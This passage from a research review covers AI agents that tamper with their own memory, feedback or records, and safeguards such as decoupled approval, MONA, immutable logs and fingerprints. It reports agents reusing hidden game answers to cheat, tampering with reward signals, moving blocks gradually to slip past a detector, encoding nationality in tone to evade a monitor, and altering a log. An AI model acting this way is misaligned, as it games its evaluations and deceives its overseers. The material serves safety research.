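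The new session could see the full record of both tools and the result of the last run, so the lesson contained no new evidence, but it still affected the choice. Across 11 models, sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading either an irrelevant note or a lesson that the model had written from a successful run.

The effect was largest, about 18 percentage points, when the record had no information on whether failures were independent. Switching tools was not clearly a mistake in those cases, since a recent failure might have indicated a continuing fault. When each failure was recorded as an isolated event, the effect was about 4 points.

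Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect, of up to 35 points. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the analysis put the effect below 10 points.

After the failure, the models often wrote lessons that steered later sessions away from a good decision. If they had been protecting a flattering view of themselves, they should have blamed bad luck instead. People in Zimmermann's experiment made the opposite kind of mistake by forgetting bad news about their test scores. Nakayashiki also tested lessons from runs in which the worse tool had succeeded by luck. These lessons barely changed later choices, though he warns that this doesn't show they are harmless.

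### Harmful habits learned from success

Some agents develop harmful habits from records that may be accurate. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a coding agent, based on a large Qwen model, that summarized strategies from three rounds of software repair. Once it had these summaries, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The summaries were about fixing software, so the agent had no apparent reason to write them in a way that weakened its refusals.

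In another experiment, an agent handled simulated customer service requests for 100 rounds and remembered its ratings. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The refund had in fact earned a high rating, so the agent didn't need a false belief to develop this habit.

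The researchers also wrote 40 test cases with ready-made memories of past actions and their ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern of highly rated actions against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the models behaved unsafely in these tests without the memories.

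Agents can also remember how to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of *Wordle* in a row and kept their memory between games. The answers were hidden, but the models could find them. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often took several games to discover that they could do this. Once a model had used a hidden answer, it almost always did so again. Two other models never cheated in this test.

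These agents were responding to an incentive, but it was an incentive to repeat an action, not to falsify a record.

### Which studies separate motive from error

To test the bridge agent for a motive, a researcher could give three copies the same photographs and instructions. The city would reward one copy for each bridge its notes list as sound, another for each bridge they list as cracked, and the third only for accurate notes. If the rewards influence what the agent writes, the copy rewarded for sound bridges should miss more cracks, and the copy rewarded for cracked bridges should report more cracks that don't exist. If the agent makes mistakes only because it reads or summarizes badly, all three copies should make about the same mistakes.

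Varying how much the models stand to gain matters because their errors can be skewed in one direction even without a motive. The models' grades for their own summaries were skewed even when the grades earned them nothing.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did only the gain from a false record change? |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | Whether the model's grade set its reward | Yes |
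| Ying and colleagues | The goal that guided the agent's new instructions | No, the instructions changed too |
| Asadolahi and colleagues | How they corrected the stored grades | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | How the agent condensed its experience | No |
| Dixit and colleagues | Whether the agent kept its diagnoses, and what feedback it received | No |
| Nakayashiki | Which note the new session read | No |
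| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | Whether the agent had memories of past tasks | No |

Only the self-grading experiment meets the test. Neither the altered log in the *Darwin Godel Machine* nor the shop agent's invented meeting was compared with a case in which the agent had nothing to gain.

None of these studies shows an agent misleading its own later session because it gains from doing so. Nakayashiki's experiment could be adapted to test for this, since it already has one session write a lesson and another act on it. A researcher could reward the first session for recommending the worse tool and compare its lessons with those of a session given no such reward. The session that reads the lesson would need to be denied the full record of both tools, so that a false recommendation could lead it to choose the worse one.

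## Safeguards against belief and memory tampering

Developers can try to remove an agent's motive for falsifying its records, stop it from changing them, or limit the harm from false records. Most tests of these safeguards used agents that made honest mistakes or that outsiders had tricked. These tests show a safeguard's drawbacks and which errors it catches, but they provide less evidence of how well it would work against an agent that gains by tampering.

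### Removing the motive

An agent that scores plans by its present beliefs expects to do worse if it leaves a false note for its later sessions, provided that its model is accurate, those sessions share its aims, and its utility doesn't depend on its beliefs. For an agent that is still learning its goal, the constraint against shifting its own expected beliefs offers similar protection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that scores outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time, so that an agent can't raise its score by changing what people will want.

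These measures only work if the designer can write down the planner's scoring rule. Language-model agents learn most of their behavior in training, so their developers have to adjust the training signal instead.

The simplest safeguard is to stop an agent's own records from determining its score. In the self-grading experiment, this reduced grade inflation but didn't eliminate it. The city could reward the bridge agent based on an engineer's spot checks instead of the number of entries that read "sound". Spot checks cost money, and they fail if the engineer relies on the agent's notes.

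#### Decoupled approval

An agent may also be able to alter an outside grade before it reaches the learning algorithm. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method that, under certain assumptions, removes the incentive to do this without anyone having to detect the tampering.

The method uses approval, which is a supervisor's score for how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term effects. Because the score already covers the future, the agent only has to learn which action has the highest approval now. In the simpler of two versions, each training step works as follows:

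1. The agent draws an action at random from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor scores the query, not the action the agent took.
4. The agent receives this score, which its own action may have altered.
5. Training adjusts the probability of the query according to the score.

Suppose the bridge agent can either inspect a girder, which the supervisor scores at 1, or interfere with the feedback line, which she scores at 0. Interfering adds 10 to the next score that arrives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

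| Action being scored | True approval | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the girder | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Interfere with the feedback | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the extra 10 is added only when the agent is being scored for interfering, so it learns to interfere. With decoupling, the extra 10 is added half the time, whichever action the supervisor is scoring. This raises both averages by 5, so inspecting still averages 1 more than interfering.

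Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be with honest feedback. A bonus that is equal for every query does not favour any action over another, so its effects cancel out.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Suppose instead that interfering adds 10 only to scores for interfering. If the agent interferes with probability *p*, the average score for interfering is 10*p*, which exceeds the score of 1 for inspecting when *p* is above 0.1. Training would therefore reinforce interfering if it was already common but remove it if it was rare. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their guarantee might extend to cases where such actions are rare enough, but they didn't prove it.

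#### The REALab experiments

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Ordinary simulations send the agent its reward through a channel it can't influence. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

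In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives the results after training.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
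| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone, without decoupling. An agent that optimizes only its next score has no incentive to seek out the blocks, although it still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one version to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from moving the blocks.

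The detector stopped 98% of episodes by an agent that tampered in the ordinary way. A separate agent, trained against the detector with the penalty, learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

These results depended on very good feedback. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People couldn't give that much feedback, and they may find it hard to judge actions that the agent never takes.

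#### Later work on approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the short-sighted part of this approach for language models. Their method trains each step only on its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. If the bridge agent learned this way, Friday's score would never reinforce Monday's edit.

One of their tests has a model write a record that a later step relies on. The model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.

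With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA-trained model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The hidden signal made the later decision more accurate by the test's standard, so the model was evading the monitor rather than deceiving itself. Still, the test shows that rewarding a later step can change what a model writes in an earlier one.

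MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as the approval, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that are rewarded within a single step, such as a false note that fools the overseer immediately, and it can stop a model from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

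*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. In a small grid world, the agent could cheat by blocking a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, it also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used very short training runs, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

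### Protecting the record

DeChant recommends letting users add and delete an agent's memories but preventing the agent from editing them. Agents also need short notes that they can revise, so a developer can give the agent an editable summary and keep a separate raw log that nobody can overwrite. The surrounding software saves every observation and action in the log, because an agent that wrote the log could enter a falsehood at the start, and the log would preserve it. For the bridge agent, the log would hold Monday's photographs and every version of the note.

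#### Logs and sources

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested several safeguards for records of what an agent has permission to do. In their benchmark, one model reads a series of messages and keeps a memory of the permissions in them. A second model sees only this memory and decides whether to carry out requests.

In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". One model then adds refreshments to the permission, and a second model orders them. No attacker is involved, and the first model gains nothing from the error.

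When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With the memory corrected, it did so in only 1 of 390 trials. A model that behaves well when its memory is accurate therefore offers little protection when the memory is false.

The table shows the effect of four changes on memories that the first model updated one batch of messages at a time. The starting rates differ partly because the researchers used two ways of averaging across purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

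| Change | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Log of permission changes that the model can't alter | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Keeping only entries with approved sources | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Telling the model to check who granted each permission | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuilding the memory from all the messages every three batches | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

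With the log, the model only reported what had changed in each batch. Other software stored these reports permanently and worked out the current permissions. The model could no longer distort old entries, but it could still miss new changes. If it missed a grant, the system refused legitimate requests, and if it missed a withdrawal, the old permission stayed active. Keeping the original messages as well would let someone find these omissions.

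Recording the source of each memory helps a reader distinguish what the agent observed from what it inferred or was told. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an outside claim can reappear in an agent's memory as its own experience. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, traces every memory entry to its origin and labels each one separately. If it labelled whole sessions, one untrusted web page would cause everything in the session to be marked untrusted.

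Recording sources would also expose some circular records. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the second model's decisions back to the first, the first model created 171 permissions that cited only this log, compared with 4 when it received neutral messages instead. The bridge agent might likewise cite its own earlier entry as evidence that a girder is sound.

An entry can cite the correct source and still be wrong. The source filter let through entries that cited the right manager but misstated what she had allowed, and it deleted valid entries that also cited a colleague. Telling the model to check sources worked well in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4% because the model produced more malformed updates. The software rejected these updates, so old permissions stayed in place.

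#### A small memory that checks a large one

Protecting a large memory can take a lot of resources, so Hibbard suggested using a small protected memory to check a larger open one. One way to do this is with cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from data. Almost any change to the data gives a different code. The software could store a 32-byte fingerprint of each memory entry where the agent can't reach it, then recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the stored ones before the next session starts.

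If each memory entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint, checking them reveals deletions as well as changes. This would also catch the forgeries that Orseau and Ring showed an agent could miss. But the check can't recover the original text or detect falsehoods that were in an entry from the beginning.

#### Operating-system permissions

An operating system can stop a program from writing to certain files. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested how well this protects the files that shape an agent's later behaviour, including its memories, instructions and settings. They assumed that an outsider had taken control of the agent's decisions, for instance through text hidden in a document, and that the agent then changed its files using its normal permissions.

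Some of these harmful changes look the same to the operating system as legitimate ones, because the same program writes to the same file in the same way. They differ in what the text means and why the agent wrote it, which ordinary file permissions don't take into account. The same would be true if a bridge agent changed "cracked" to "sound" for its own benefit.

Simple read-only settings did not block some ways of changing a memory file. Three stronger controls blocked all six kinds of change tested, but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

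Monitoring involved a similar trade-off. One detector flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of 60 ordinary sessions. Two others flagged 3 of the ordinary sessions, but could assess only 23 of the attacks, of which they caught 15 and 13. System records correctly showed which program had changed which file in all 21 attacks examined for this purpose and in all 21 matching harmless sessions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that updates to such files need a separate decision. For example, a trusted program could review each update, or the agent could have set times for making them. For the bridge agent, the program might require a new photograph before accepting a change from "cracked" to "sound".

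*ClawMMU* (2026) proposes moving memory protection out of individual applications, as operating systems did for ordinary programs. Its planned tests, which had not been run as of October 2026, will measure how often the owner has to approve an action. Encryption is a weaker safeguard against tampering because an agent with the key can still encrypt a false note. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), work on protecting long-term agent memory has focused on confidentiality and has only partly addressed where entries came from and whether they are current.

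### Limiting the damage

A false memory entry does less harm if the agent can still see the alternatives. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which stores rival conclusions with a probability for each. Suppose an agent's request to an online service times out. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, and the agent would then avoid it and never learn otherwise. BeliefMem also keeps the possibility of a temporary limit on requests, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

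If new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with probability *p*, the new probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. Suppose the bridge agent's memory gives "crack" 0.6 and "rust" 0.3, and a new photograph supports rust with strength 0.5. Rust rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The system lowers the rival conclusion to 0.25 and archives the earlier versions. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because each measures the support for one conclusion separately.

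Liao and colleagues report that BeliefMem had the best average performance among the methods they compared on a test of memory for long conversations and a test of household tasks. But its formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. If the agent counts the same photograph three times at a strength of 0.3, the probability reaches 0.66, and after ten times, 0.97. The agent's model also judges how strong the evidence is, so an agent with a motive could overstate it.

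#### Checking against outcomes

An agent can check a memory against an outside source before relying on it. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a check can correct inflated scores only if it tracks the truth and its errors don't simply repeat the memory's bias. If the memory is an agent's note about a bridge girder, a new photograph of the girder could meet this condition, but a second model that reads only the note probably wouldn't.

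Cerruti and colleagues found that models were poor at choosing between possible memories. When a model wrote eight versions of a memory, at least one was exactly right in 54.2% of cases, but the model picked an exactly right version in only 23.8%. A different model did so in 25.0%. When the model updated a memory in stages, it corrected existing errors only about 2% of the time.

Outside checks take time and money, so an agent can't make one for every entry. In the bridge case, suppose a fresh inspection lowers the agent's payoff by 3 and always gives the right answer. If the note reads "sound", the inspection is worth making when the chance that the note is wrong is between 3% and 70%. The agent does better to skip the inspection and open the bridge if the chance is lower than that, or close it if the chance is higher.

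#### Rebuilding and restoring

With raw records, an agent can replace a bad summary instead of patching it. Rebuilding the summary this way was the only change in Cerruti and colleagues' table that reduced unauthorized actions without blocking more legitimate ones, though the model had to read 1.2 to 3 times as much text. Timing also mattered. In a small test on purchasing, 2.5% of unauthorized requests succeeded when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% did when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The bridge agent should therefore rebuild its summary just before Friday's decision.

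Rebuilding a memory summary from records corrects accumulated mistakes, but an agent that gains from a false summary could write the same one again. In that case, another model or a person should do the rebuilding, using records that the agent can't alter.

If there are no raw records, an old backup may help. With backups kept out of the agent's reach, Chen and colleagues restored its files after all eight attacks they tried. If the agent could reach the backups, an attack that also destroyed them left nothing to restore. Somebody still has to decide which backup is trustworthy, and restoring it erases any legitimate work done since. The alternative is to repair only the bad entry and whatever depended on it, which is easier if the source of each entry is stored.

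### When forgetting is legitimate

A log that keeps everything also keeps memories that there are good reasons to delete. DeChant warns that agents' memories could invade people's privacy, and the medical system that looks for blood donors may need to delete what it learns before people will trust it. Old photographs take up storage, and mistaken entries can mislead later sessions.

Whether a change to memory counts as tampering depends on its motive, which can't be seen in the memory file. A workable rule is to treat a deletion as legitimate if the same policy would have removed the entry had it supported the opposite conclusion, and if later sessions can tell that something is missing. Someone other than the agent should set the policy, and software should apply it on a fixed schedule so that the agent can't time deletions to suit itself.

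Under this rule, the city may delete all photographs after 90 days, whatever they show, but the agent may not save space by deleting only reports of cracks. Corrections need new evidence, and changing "sound" to "cracked" should require evidence as strong as changing "cracked" to "sound". The old entry should stay in the log with the correction below it, unless there is a privacy reason to remove it.

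Each deletion from an agent's memory should leave a visible mark, because the agent in a later session can allow for a report it knows is missing but not for a false one it trusts.

A single deletion may not show whether the agent followed the policy, but a pattern of deletions can. If the agent has deleted 10% of the entries about sound girders (10 of 100) and 40% of those about cracked ones (10 of 25), somebody should investigate. The difference could still have an innocent cause, such as crack reports being older on average.

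Privacy also limits what the mark can contain. "HIV result deleted" beside a rejected donor's name could reveal the result, so the system should record only that it applied its deletion policy to a batch of entries. A fingerprint of a yes-or-no answer can also reveal the answer, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The system should delete such fingerprints along with the answers, and remove the answers from its backups.

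### What each safeguard covers

Most of these safeguards protect the memory store. To catch harmful changes to an agent's weights or predictive model, developers also need to test the agent on tasks it can't influence and compare its performance before and after each change, as in the household-task experiment.

| Safeguard | Place of intervention it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring plans by present beliefs | All four, for agents that plan explicitly | Errors in the model, or later sessions with other aims |
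| Outside scoring of records | Memory store | A grader who relies on the same records |
| Decoupled approval | Observations, specifically feedback | Tampering that raises only its own score |
| Short-sighted training with approval | All four, if tampering pays off only later | A false record that fools the overseer at once |
| Raw log that the agent can't change | Memory store | False observations, or events that the software never recorded |
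| Stored source for every entry | Memory store | A misreported statement from a genuine source |
| Protected fingerprints | Memory store, and files holding the program or weights | Falsehoods present from the start |
| Operating-system permissions | Memory store, and files holding the program or weights | Harmful changes made through permitted updates |
| Rival conclusions with probabilities | Memory store | Overstated or repeated evidence |
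| Checks against outside outcomes | All four, where a false belief leads to a testable claim | Errors that come to light too late |
| Rebuilding from raw episodes | Memory store | A rebuilder with the same motive |
| Protected backups | Memory store, and files holding the program or weights | Corruption older than the backup |
| Reserved tasks before and after a change | Predictive model, and weights or program | Changes that the tasks don't test |
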